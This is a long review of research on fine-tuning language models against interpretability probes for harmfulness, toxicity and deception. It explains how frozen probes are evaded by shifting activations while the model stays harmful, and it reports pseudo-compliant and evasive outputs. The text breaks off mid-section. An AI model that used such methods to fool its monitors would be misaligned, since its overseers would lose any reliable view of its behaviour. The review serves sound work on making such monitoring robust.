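In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) provide a case in which the model's beliefs changed along with the probe's score. They fitted truth probes on unmodified chat models and used them to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. They then fine-tuned the models on invented documents meant to instil traits such as concern for animal welfare.

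On Qwen3 14B, the average AUROC of the frozen probes fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But the model had also become more credulous. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, so some of the probes' apparent errors may be correct readings of a model that now confuses fiction with fact. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC fell only to 0.82.

The researchers also trained a LoRA adapter on the Qwen base model with the same documents and added it to the chat model. AUROC then fell only to 0.75, so the same data can cause different amounts of drift depending on which model the adapter was trained on.

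### The control for a penalty experiment

The right control is a model trained without the penalty (λ = 0) but with the same starting model, data, adapters, optimizer settings and number of steps. The experimenter scores both models with the same frozen probe, at the same layer and threshold. Both models should process the same fixed texts, because otherwise a difference in what they write could be mistaken for a difference in their internal representations.

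Suppose the detection rate starts at 74% and ends at 5% with the penalty. If the control, fine-tuned without the penalty, also ends at 74%, the penalty accounts for all 69 percentage points of the fall. If the control ends at 37%, about the rate after the Mistral update, the penalty accounts for only 32 points. Results from fresh probes and behaviour tests need the same comparison, since they can also change without a penalty.

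In Wehner and Fritz's design, the control is fine-tuning on the toxic comments without the probe term. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, setting λ to zero would leave only the KL anchor, which has no gradient at the start, so the model would never change. The control is therefore the original model, and any fall in the frozen probe's score on fixed texts must come from the penalty.

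This doesn't show that penalizing this particular probe caused the fall, because another objective that moved the activations as far might also have degraded the probe. Penalizing a probe fitted on shuffled labels, with the same anchor, would test that. General drift is already an unlikely explanation for those runs, however, because their activations shifted along −w, whereas ordinary fine-tuning in Shire and Kim's experiments moved activations almost perpendicular to w.

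## Fine-tuning against a frozen probe

Two controlled studies have included a frozen probe in the training loss and then tested the model with a separate measure of behaviour and newly trained probes. In one, a harmfulness probe stopped flagging harmful text within a few training steps, although the model kept writing it. In the other, a toxicity probe ranked toxic replies above harmless ones almost as well after training as before. Both penalties changed behaviour modestly at most, and in both studies a newly trained linear probe could still detect the concept.

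### Harmfulness in Llama and Mistral

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses models that comply with harmful requests, because the penalty has little harmful text to act on when a model refuses. The two models are the copy of Llama 3 8B without refusals and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which Mistral released without any moderation mechanism.

Training took 50 steps. At each step the model answered 8 harmful and 8 benign prompts, using at most 256 tokens per answer, so it wrote only 800 answers over the whole run. The prompts came from different datasets than the probe's training examples. Each step also used 16 benign exchanges for the anchor, taken from a fixed pool of 1,000.

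The hinge penalty went to zero, which means practically every token, harmful or benign, scored below −1. In both models, the average scores of the two classes fell together until the harmful average was on the benign side of the boundary.

For Llama, the researchers also plotted individual activations over the first five steps. Harmful and benign activations all shift along −w but stay separated from each other, until the probe flags no harmful completions. Five steps cover 80 answers, or at most about 20,000 tokens. The plots do not give a detection rate for each step, so they do not show when detection collapsed within those five steps. For Mistral, the researchers provide only the falling averages.

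This speed is unsurprising, since the anchor does not resist changes at the start. But once all the tokens score below −1, only the anchor still has a gradient, and it pulls the model back towards its original outputs on benign text. For the rest of the run, nothing in the loss trains the model to become less harmful.

Harmfulness therefore levelled off. On 100 harmful prompts, the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for both models and all types of probe. For a closer comparison, the researchers took the least harmful checkpoint of each run that kept at least 95% of the original model's capability, and tested it on 40 other harmful prompts. Picking the best of up to 50 checkpoints favours the penalty. The table also includes the frozen non-linear polytope, a set of 16 probes on non-linear features of the activation.

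| Model | Penalty | Harmfulness | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | Fresh linear probe's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | none (original) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | linear probe | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | non-linear polytope | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | none (original) | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
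| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | linear probe | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | non-linear polytope | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scores 0.09 on the same prompts, and even the best frozen-probe result is far from that.

Some of the small improvements may be noise. When the researchers scored the same four checkpoints again on the same 40 prompts, they got 0.53 and 0.59 for Mistral and 0.58 and 0.67 for Llama. These scores differ from the first ones by 0.04 to 0.08, and the polytopes' improvements of 0.06 and 0.13 are not much larger.

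The linear probe's effect on Llama is probably real. Harmfulness fell by 0.23 in the first scoring and by 0.18 in the second. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with an agreeing phrase, harmfulness fell from 0.72 to 0.41. A common shift can partly steer a model's behaviour, so a partial improvement does not rule out evasion. The anchor was also weaker for Llama, which may have left more room for behaviour to change.

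On Mistral, even the partial improvement was fragile. After the researchers applied a standard procedure for removing refusals, the two checkpoints scored 0.68 and 0.72, close to the original model's 0.73.

The penalty did little damage to the models' capabilities. The average of the three capability scores changed by no more than 0.01 in any of the four runs, although Llama's IFEval score fell by 0.06 with the linear probe. The models also didn't become overcautious. The fine-tuned models refused at most 1% of 250 safe prompts that sound alarming, compared with 1–2% for the original models.

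After fine-tuning against a linear probe, fresh linear probes separated harmful from benign text as well as before. The AUROC values are for the best layer on 250 held-out texts per class, with a standard error of about 0.015, so the changes of 0.00 and +0.01 in these runs are negligible. The drops of 0.03 and 0.02 after training against the polytope could be a slight loss of readability or chance.

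The researchers also fitted new probes at every layer and every step of the frozen-probe runs. These probes stayed accurate throughout, so the later layers did not scramble the concept.

Harmfulness fell much further when the researchers refitted the probe during training than when they kept it frozen, with the same adapters, prompts and loss. So 50 steps with small adapters were enough to change what the models do, but the frozen probe stopped providing a useful signal.

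The failure of the non-linear polytope is more surprising, because the argument that one common shift satisfies the penalty covers only linear probes. The non-linear detectors first compute the features ReLU(Eh + e), each of which is zero when its entry of Eh + e is negative. A common shift could perhaps make the entries for the features that indicate harm negative for all texts, which would set those features to zero. The researchers plotted the shift only for the linear probe, so it is unknown whether this happened. The models ended up similarly harmful with all four types of frozen detector the researchers tried (linear or non-linear, single or multiple).

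*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a conference abstract, describes the same outcome for frozen probes. The model keeps its capabilities, most of its answers remain harmful, and its activations move across the probe's fixed boundary. The design is so similar that the abstract is probably an earlier account of the same project, and it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

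### Toxicity in Gemma

Wehner and Fritz addressed a different problem, in which a developer may want a model to learn from unfiltered text, such as social media posts, without picking up its tone. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B for one pass over 10,000 toxic comments, using the base version because the chat version rarely gives toxic replies. Each comment appeared in a prompt that asked for a response to it. The penalty used a frozen linear probe at layer 20, with λ = 1.

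The experiment compared three runs: one without a penalty, one with a single probe, and one with ten probes that rotated from batch to batch. The original model gave toxic replies to 22% of the test prompts.

| | No penalty | One probe | Ten probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic replies | 38% | 35% | 35% |
| AUROC, probes in the loss | 0.974 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| AUROC, held-out probes | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.943 |
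| AUROC, fresh probes | 0.958 | 0.973 | 0.957 |
| Perplexity, toxic comments | 33.28 | 33.45 | 33.57 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | 34.20 | 33.90 | 34.00 |

Fine-tuning on the comments raised toxicity by 16 percentage points, and the penalty reduced that increase by 3 points, or three replies on the 100 test prompts. If the two sets of replies were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. Using the same prompts in every run probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with only one random seed and describe their results as noisy.

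The appendix gives an idea of how noisy these results are. In a separate set of runs, toxicity was 40% without a penalty and 37% with ten alternating probes at λ = 1, so results for the same nominal settings differed by 2 points between the two sets. The gap between the two conditions was again 3 points, which is mildly encouraging, but these data can't rule out that the penalty had no effect on behaviour.

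A larger λ did not help much. In the same appendix, Wehner and Fritz tried λ values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and three ways of combining ten probes: averaging their probabilities, picking one at random for each batch, or using them in turn. Toxicity ranged from 32% to 42%. The average over the three methods was 37%, 39%, 37% and 37% as λ increased.

Taking turns gave the lowest average, about 35%, so they adopted it. But each of the twelve figures comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so the ranking of the methods could easily be due to chance.

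The results at high weights make a weak penalty an unlikely explanation for the model's continued toxicity. The next-token loss at the end of training is about 3.5 (the logarithm of the perplexity), while the penalty can reach 1,000 when λ = 1,000. Even at a score of z = 5, where the probability penalty is nearly flat, the factor in front of w would be about 7, far above the hinge's factor of 1. A penalty this strong should have lowered the probe's score substantially, but Wehner and Fritz report no probe scores for those runs. If the score did fall, the model must have lowered it without becoming much less toxic.

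In the main experiment, the model learned the toxic text nearly as well with the penalty as without it. With the penalty, perplexity was less than 1% higher on the comments and slightly lower on Wikipedia.

The AUROC of the probe used in the loss fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.942. Shifting all scores by the same amount would not change the AUROC, so toxic and non-toxic replies seem to have moved closer together along w. If both classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, the distance between their means would have fallen from 2.7 to 2.2 standard deviations. Some of this change may come from the test itself, since each model wrote its own replies and the probes were not all tested on the same text.

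Noise could also account for part of the decline. A fresh probe scored 0.973 after training with one penalized probe and 0.958 after training without a penalty. There is no obvious reason for the penalty to make toxicity easier to detect, so this gap of 0.015 may be random variation. The probe's decline of 0.032 is about twice as large.

Training against ten probes had no clear benefit over training against one. Each of the ten was in the loss for only a tenth of the batches, and their average AUROC fell half as much as the single probe's. But toxicity was the same in both cases, and held-out probes did slightly worse after training against ten. In the same paper, Wehner and Fritz reduced toxicity much more by using probe scores to label preference data.

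### Why one probe collapsed and the other barely declined

The two results differ largely because they use different statistics. The collapse in the Llama experiment was measured at a fixed threshold, while the Gemma result is an AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If Llama's activations all shifted in nearly the same way, as the plots suggest, the frozen probe's AUROC would have stayed high there too. The Gemma probe may also have stopped flagging toxic replies at its old threshold without any effect on the reported AUROC.

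Reporting both statistics would settle this. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), which studies models compromised by fine-tuning on a small number of examples, includes a suitable test. It keeps a frozen probe's weights, resets only the threshold using benign prompts run through the changed model, and compares the probe's accuracy at the new and old thresholds. If fine-tuning shifted the scores of benign and harmful prompts by the same amount, the reset should restore the probe without any new harmful examples. Running this test on the two penalty experiments would show how much of the damage lies in the threshold alone.

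The experiments also penalize different text, which could be one reason the Gemma probe decayed less. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers penalize answers similar to those their probe learned from. Wehner and Fritz fit and test their probes on replies but penalize the toxic comments, so reply scores change only to the extent that the penalty's effect carries over from the comments.

Another difference is that nothing opposes the penalty at the first step in the Llama experiment, whereas in the Gemma experiment the task loss has a gradient from the start, and representing toxicity well probably helps to reduce that loss. The probability penalty at λ = 1 is also weaker than the hinge.

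The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast, since the milder decay came after training on 10,000 comments and the collapse came after training on at most 80 answers. Model size might matter, and so might the difference between base and chat models. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

### Training a model to be easier to detect

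*Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a post on an online forum, describes an attempt to use the same gradient in the opposite direction, to make a model's lies easier for a frozen probe to catch. The title refers to the argument that nobody should train a model against interpretability tools.

The author fitted a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using code and data from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. The training examples were role-plays in which the model had an incentive to lie, and GPT-4 judged whether it did. The author then fine-tuned the model on the same examples, with a loss that combined the probe's classification loss and a KL term.

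This objective has no solution as simple as shifting all activations by the same vector. Its gradient pushes deceptive activations along +w and honest ones along −w, so the model has to move the two classes apart.

Detection improved on role-plays held out of training. It got worse on two other sets of lies. In one, the prompt tells the model to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. The other has pairs of similar prompts, only one of which gives a reason to lie. Before fine-tuning, the probe had worked well on the first set and reasonably well on the second. It had never worked usefully on a more realistic scenario about insider trading.

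The author blames overfitting, since the rank-64 adapters had many parameters for a small dataset. Smaller adapters helped. Rank 32 was roughly the best compromise, where the probe kept its gains on the role-plays and generalized better than at rank 64. But the probe did not generalize as well at any rank as it had before fine-tuning. Fitting the probe on the simple facts before fine-tuning on the role-plays gave similar or slightly worse results. In earlier runs without the KL term, the model soon stopped producing coherent text.

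It is unclear what the model learned to write along w. It might be a feature of the role-plays unrelated to lying, or a genuine sign of one kind of deception that is rare in the other datasets. The author gives odds of five to one in favor of the unrelated feature. In either case, w no longer had quite the same meaning as in the original model. Freezing a probe fixes its direction but not what the model represents along that direction, which is also what makes evasion possible.

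The weaker generalization is not inevitable. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters to make invented names, dates and citations easier to detect. They trained the probe together with the adapters instead of freezing it, on about 25,000 labelled samples. On Llama 3.1 8B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.854 for a probe on the unmodified model. AUROC rose by the same amount on medical questions from a dataset left out of training. On mathematics problems, where the task was to spot wrong answers, it rose from 0.845 to 0.885.

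The larger Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar gain on the medical questions but not on mathematics. Its AUROC on mathematics rose only from 0.864 to 0.875, and the share of wrong answers caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 69% to 65%. The better generalization overall could come from more varied data or from letting the probe adapt, and comparing the two experiments can't separate these causes.

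Obeso and colleagues also found that this training changed the model's outputs substantially when the loss had no term to preserve them. When the KL term had half the total weight, the divergence from the original model was only 0.0046, and AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was still 0.890. Most of the gain in detection therefore required almost no change in what the model writes. In some runs with little regularization, however, they noticed that the model admitted uncertainty more often instead of inventing an answer, which the loss did not directly encourage.

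## Refitting the probe while the model trains

A frozen probe stops providing a useful signal once the model's activations have crossed its boundary. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* therefore also tests updated probes, which the researchers refit after every change to the model. With updated probes, harmfulness and dishonesty fell substantially, and fresh linear probes could still detect them. However, the models trained against harmfulness rarely refused harmful requests. They often gave evasive or broken answers instead, and brief further training on ordinary conversations undid the improvement.

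### The training loop

Each training step begins as it does with a frozen probe. The current model answers harmful and benign prompts, the probe scores only the answer tokens, and the optimizer updates the adapters once while the probe stays fixed. The updated model then processes the probe's 1,500 labelled training completions again, and the researchers refit the probe to the new activations before the next step. These completions and their labels never change, and the model's own answers need no labels.

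The researchers tried two ways of refitting. A continued probe starts from its previous weights and trains for another 2,000 steps. A restarted probe starts from scratch and trains for 5,000 steps, as in the original fit. For the non-linear polytope, the set of 16 probes on non-linear features, the continued refit takes 500 steps and changes only the final weights w and constants b, leaving the features fixed.

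### Why a shift no longer pays

In the earlier worked example, harmful tokens had an average score of 2 and benign tokens −2, and a common shift lowered every score by 4. A frozen probe then no longer detected the harmful tokens. But the labelled texts shift too, so refitting the probe gives the same w and a b that is 4 higher. Harmful tokens again score 2 on average, and the penalty returns to its original value.

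Rotating or stretching the activations doesn't help either. If fine-tuning applies the same invertible affine map to all of them, a refitted linear probe can undo the change, as Dingeto's maps did for drifted probes, and give every text its old score. The scores match exactly only if each refit finds the best possible probe and doesn't restrict the size of its weights. The actual refits are short and include a little weight decay, but the model changes only a little between them.

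The penalty falls permanently only if the model's own answers move relative to the labelled texts or the two labelled classes merge. The table continues the example under the assumption that half of the tokens the model writes are harmful at the start.

| Change in the model | Average penalty after the refit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.54 |
| All activations shift, rotate or stretch together | 1.54 |
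| All answers score like the labelled benign texts | 0.08 |
| No linear probe can separate the labelled classes | between 0 and 2 |

If the concept has been erased, the best linear probe has w = 0. When harmful and benign tokens are equally common in the labelled set, any constant b from −1 to 1 fits equally well, so the penalty could end up higher or lower than before. Erasing the concept therefore doesn't reliably reduce the loss, while writing harmless answers works well.

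Refitting rules out the easiest kind of evasion but not every kind, so a model could still reach the third row without writing harmless answers. Broken text might score low, or the model might come to represent its own harmful answers differently from the labelled ones. It can't simply treat its own writing as a separate case, because a transformer computes the same activations for a text whether it has just written it or receives it as input. But its answers may differ from the labelled texts in style or subject, and training could exploit those differences.

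As with a frozen probe, no gradient passes through the choice of words. Behaviour probably changes because later layers predict the next token from the penalized activations. The penalty from a frozen probe changes those activations for only a few steps, but the penalty from an updated probe keeps changing them as long as the model's answers look harmful. Activations that resemble those of benign text should eventually lead to benign continuations.

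### Results for harmfulness

The researchers selected and tested checkpoints as they had with frozen probes, requiring them to keep at least 95% of the original capability. The table also gives the scores when the model is forced to open its answer with agreement, and it includes DPO, a standard method that trains on pairs of answers, in this case 750 pairs.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | With forced opening | Fresh linear probe's AUROC |
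| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | none (original) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | linear probe, continued | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | linear probe, restarted | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | non-linear polytope, continued | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | non-linear polytope, restarted | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 0.15 | 0.66 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | none (original) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
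| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | linear probe, continued | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | linear probe, restarted | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | non-linear polytope, continued | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | non-linear polytope, restarted | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | DPO | 0.52 | 0.73 | – |

The gap to the frozen probes, which had left harmfulness between 0.53 and 0.67, is far too large to be noise.

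The exact values are less certain, because all eight probe-trained checkpoints scored higher when the researchers tested them again, by 0.03 to 0.16. The largest increase was for the Llama model with the restarted polytope, which went from 0.22 to 0.38. That is still half the original model's score, but no longer close to the 0.09 of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The 95% criterion also hides some variation between the capability tests. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell in all eight runs, by 1 to 9 percentage points and by 5 on average. Part of the drop on Llama may be due to a luckily high starting score, because the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct also scored 6 points below the copy without refusals. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports a modest loss of capability, which seems fair.

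### How durable the change is

The researchers applied the standard procedure for removing refusals to the trained models. It raised the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the harmfulness of the four models with continued probes by only −0.03 to +0.07, probably because these models hardly ever refuse and the procedure has little to remove. Restarted probes gave less protection, and three of the four models trained with them became more harmful by about 0.2.

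Further fine-tuning was much more damaging. After the researchers trained the four Llama models on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 for the continued polytope model and from 0.08 to 0.91 for the restarted linear probe model. The other two models also lost their safety. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.12 after the same training.

The researchers suggest that the new behaviour depends on a small adapter on top of a model that still complies with harmful requests, and that further training easily overrides the adapter. They have not tested this. Llama 3 8B Instruct also became unsafe once a fifth of the conversations were harmful. But a developer who wants to keep training a model on harmless data would have to do the probe training last, or repeat it afterwards.

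### One probe or sixteen

With continued refitting, the polytope of 16 probes gave lower harmfulness than the single linear probe on both models, in both rounds of testing. The difference was largest on Llama, where harmfulness was 0.05 with the polytope and 0.22 with the single probe. The two detected harmful text in the original models about equally well, so the polytope's advantage doesn't come from better detection at the start.

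The advantage disappears with restarted probes. On Llama the single probe did better in both rounds, and on Mistral the order changed between rounds. Each setting appears to have had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

A more direct test varied the number of probes in Mistral's polytope from 1 to 64. The trade-off between harmfulness and capability stayed almost the same, improving slightly only at 64. A single linear probe did comparably well. The number of probes, and whether they are linear, therefore seems to matter much less than whether they are refitted as the model trains.

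### Preference training, steering and rewards

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to write the preferred one. For a closer comparison on Mistral, the researchers tested DPO and fine-tuning with updated probes on the same sets of 500 to 5,000 pairs, each with one harmful and one benign answer. Fine-tuning with updated probes gave a better trade-off between safety and capability on the smaller sets, and DPO matched it only at 5,000 pairs.

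The researchers also tried two methods that steer the model's activations while it generates text, without changing its weights. One adds a vector pointing from the harmful average to the benign average. The other moves activations back inside the polytope whenever they leave it. Both gave worse trade-offs than fine-tuning at every data size.

The difference was bigger when the answer had to start with an agreeing phrase. DPO with 750 pairs brought Mistral's harmfulness down to 0.15 on ordinary requests, but the score was 0.66 with this forced opening. DPO may mostly have changed how answers begin, whereas the probe penalty applies to every token. With 5,000 pairs, the forced-opening score fell to 0.27 on Mistral but stayed at 0.76 on Llama. DPO did better against an automated search for text that makes the model comply when added to a request. On Llama, it scored 0.03, compared with 0.13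 for the continued linear probe and 0.07 for the polytope.

The comparison matched only the number of labelled pairs. The probe method also used separate prompts for the model to answer and 1,000 benign exchanges for the anchor. DPO used a fixed set of answers and might have done better with pairs of the model's own answers.

Reinforcement learning is a stronger alternative to refitting. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested it in the same harmfulness setting in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the company Goodfire. They ran the answers of the model in training through a frozen copy of the original model, and computed rewards from a harmfulness direction in that copy. At equal capability, the trained model was less harmful than with the continuously updated probes they tested, and its harmfulness was easier to monitor. Refitting may therefore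 not be the best remedy for a frozen probe's weakness.

### What the models write instead

To find out why the harmfulness scores were low, the ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers sorted the models' answers to 100 harmful prompts into categories. They used simple rules to identify obviously broken text and GPT-5-mini to classify the rest.

At the selected checkpoints with continued probes, at most 1% of answers were explicit refusals. Most of the change came from three other kinds of answer:

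- In a soft refusal, the model steers towards something harmless without declining. Asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.
- In pseudo-compliance, the model appears to cooperate but leaves out anything usable. A script that was supposed to mine cryptocurrency on someone else's computer consisted mostly of settings and invented function calls.
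- Disrupted text is repetitive, incoherent or nearly empty. One answer was a list of numbers with nothing next to them. This category made up a large share of answers, especially on Mistral.

Some answers were off topic, such as a reflection on the beauty of nature in reply to a question about counterfeit money. Others began with inappropriate enthusiasm. One called a request for help driving a person to suicide "a wonderful topic" before listing warning signs and recommending professional help.

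All of this satisfies the loss, because the penalty requires only that an answer not resemble harmful text and the anchor covers only benign exchanges. Nothing in the objective favours a clear refusal over a recipe or a string of numbers. The capability tests miss the problem because they contain no harmful requests. On safe prompts that sound alarming, the models trained with updated probes refused at most 6% of the time, compared with 1–2% for the original models.

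These answers could be a drawback in a deployed assistant, because a user who gets a fake script instead of an explicit refusal has to find out that the model won't help. Adding examples of good refusals to the training data might fix this, but the probe would then no longer be the only source of the new behaviour.

### Results for honesty

To train for honesty, the researchers used Qwen3 14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took both the labelled texts and the training prompts from a dataset in which instructions tell a model to deceive. They probed 16 layers (20 to 35) at once and trained for 30 steps. MASK, the honesty test, uses different prompts, so the model could improve on it only if the effect carried over to other kinds of pressure.

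The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a continued linear probe, 0.70 with a non-linear polytope and 0.75 with a linear polytope. Capability stayed close to its original level, and the answers stayed coherent and on topic, unlike many in the harmfulness runs.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints using the same 100 MASK prompts on which they report the result. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors of 30 equally good checkpoints were independent, the best would exceed the average by about 10 points by chance. The effect of selection should be smaller than that, because every checkpoint answered the same prompts and neighbouring checkpoints are similar. The linear polytope's gain of 28 points is hard to explain by selection, but the single probe's gain of 16 is less certain.

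Some of the test cases also mix honesty with willingness to follow instructions. In one, a user asks for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model writes it, and the trained model objects that the animal was real. Whether a persuasive article written on request counts as a lie is debatable. In a clearer case, the model plays a public relations assistant for a church and must answer yes or no to whether the church has targeted its critics. The original model answers yes when asked plainly but no when playing this role. After training against the linear probe, it answers yes in both situations.

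### What happens to the concept

During the harmfulness runs, the updated probes rotated by up to about 90° from their original direction. Two unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so the last probe in a run with that much rotation may have had almost nothing in common with the first.

Changes in the model may not account for all of this rotation. Wehner and Fritz fitted their ten toxicity probes on one unchanged model, yet the probes' average similarity corresponds to an angle of about 76°. They used different samples of text, whereas the harmfulness probes were always refitted on the same texts, so chance should matter less here. Refitting the harmfulness probe several times on an unchanged model would show how much rotation chance alone produces.

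After training with continued probes, fresh linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Results on other datasets were mostly similar.

Training against a polytope seems to make harmfulness slightly harder for probes to detect. The AUROC of fresh probes fell by 0.02 to 0.04 in all six polytope runs, including the two with frozen probes. In the six runs with a single linear probe, it changed by no more than 0.01 in either direction. Any one of the drops in the polytope runs could be due to chance, but their consistency suggests a small real effect.

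These figures are again for the best layer in each model. Harmfulness also stayed readable at almost all the other layers, but some later layers became harder to read when the probes were restarted from scratch. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* had reported that a fresh probe separates the classes at every layer. The difference matters mostly to a developer whose monitor uses one of those later layers. It is unclear why they became harder to read, since the penalty acts at layer 19 and the later adapters are trained only by the anchor.

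None of these experiments tests why the concept survives, but their design suggests an explanation. The penalty applies to text the model writes, while the probe learns from harmful texts the model only reads. Once the probe scores the model's own answers as benign, the penalty has almost no gradient left to change how the model represents the labelled harmful texts. The penalty also doesn't apply to prompts, so the model can still recognize a harmful request, and it may need to in order to answer with a recipe.

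*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives some evidence that a model can change how it responds to harmful requests while still recognizing them as harmful. It finds that models represent whether a request is harmful along a different direction from whether to refuse it, and that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal assessment of harmfulness. But the fine-tuning didn't penalize the harmfulness representation itself, so it was a milder test than a probe penalty.

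The concept might also have survived because 50 steps is a short run, which longer training would test. Applying the penalty to the labelled texts as well would test the explanation based on reading and writing, because the model could no longer satisfy the penalty just by writing something else.

### When fresh probes fail too

Fel and colleagues describe three ways a linear probe can stop detecting a concept. The concept can drift to another direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a non-linear form that no linear probe can detect. In one of their experiments on image classifiers, for example, linear erasure left information in the covariance of the activations, and a quadratic classifier could recover it. Refitting a linear probe helps only when the concept has drifted to another direction.

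Dingeto provides an example of the second, using the same kind of small story models as in the drift tests and a pair of networks that explain activations. One network describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description. Dingeto then trained the story model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, which might seem a good way to make the descriptions more accurate.

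The training removed details of the story, such as a place or an object, from the activations at every penalty strength Dingeto tried. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, although the model predicted text as well as before.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the reconstruction keeps only the part of the activation that the description captures, Ph, where P is a projection. The squared distance ‖h − Ph‖² has the gradient

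2(h − Ph)

so each update shrinks everything that the description leaves out. If it leaves out a concept entirely, the average activations with and without the concept move closer together. Once they coincide, the theorem from *LEACE* applies, and no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

A probe penalty pushes along one direction per probe, only on the model's own answers, and stops when the scores are low enough. The probe's labels come from outside the model, so an updated probe is still trained to separate harmful from benign text. The reconstruction objective, by contrast, has no labels and acts in every direction that the description misses. If the model drops a detail that the description already lacked, the reconstruction gets no worse, so the objective doesn't discourage dropping it.

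Dingeto's result shows that gradient training can remove a concept from a layer without visibly affecting the model's predictions, but it doesn't predict what a probe penalty will do. The stories may have made this removal easy, because attention can retrieve a place or an object from earlier tokens when needed. The fresh probes were linear, so they can't rule out that the details survived in a non-linear form.

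In a case closer to a probe penalty, a small synthetic network was trained against a repeatedly refitted probe. A later linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.62, even though the network still used the feature. The network needed the feature for its task, whereas a language model can satisfy a harmfulness penalty by writing something harmless. In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments, linear probes showed no comparable drop. Even after training against non-linear polytopes, fresh linear probes still reached at least 0.84.

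## Using probe scores as rewards or labels

A probe penalty sends a gradient through the probe into the model's activations. A developer can instead use the probe's score only to rank, reward or label finished answers, without that gradient. Training then acts on what the model writes, which rules out the fastest form of evasion because that form depends on the gradient. The model can still learn wording that the probe misjudges. In one set of reinforcement learning experiments, the model's activations also moved away from what the probe detects, though apparently much more slowly than under a penalty with a gradient.

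### What changes without the gradient

Suppose a model with weights θ writes an answer y with probability π(y), and the probe gives this answer the score S(y, θ). The gradient of the average score is

∇E[S] = E[S(y, θ) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇S(y, θ)]

The ∇log π term lowers the score by making high-scoring answers less likely. The ∇S term lowers it by changing the activations on answers the model has already written. The penalties on a model's own answers in the last two sections use only ∇S. Reinforcement learning with the score as a reward uses only the ∇log π term.

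It also matters whose activations the probe reads:

| Use of the score | Activations read | Does training act on them directly? | Can shifting them improve the score? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty in the loss | model in training | yes | yes |
| Reward | model in training | no | yes |
| Reward or label | original model | no | no |
| Ranking or reward | separate model | no | no |

If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, the score S doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so ∇S is zero. Shifting all of the trained model's activations by the same vector quickly satisfies a penalty from a frozen probe that reads those activations, but it doesn't improve this reward.

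A reward also carries much less information than ∇S. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, ∇S gives the optimizer a direction for every number at every token, while a reward is one number per answer. The reward is useful only if the model's answers get different scores. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on training a model to write practice tasks, describes how a probe can classify held-out tasks accurately and still give nearly the same reward to every task the current model writes, which leaves the model with almost no training signal.

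### Scores from a separate model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a probe to rank answers without updating any weights. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, can favour it. Papadatos and Freedman fitted a linear probe on the activations of one such model, UltraRM, and subtracted the probe's sycophancy score S from the reward R:

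corrected reward = R − λ · S

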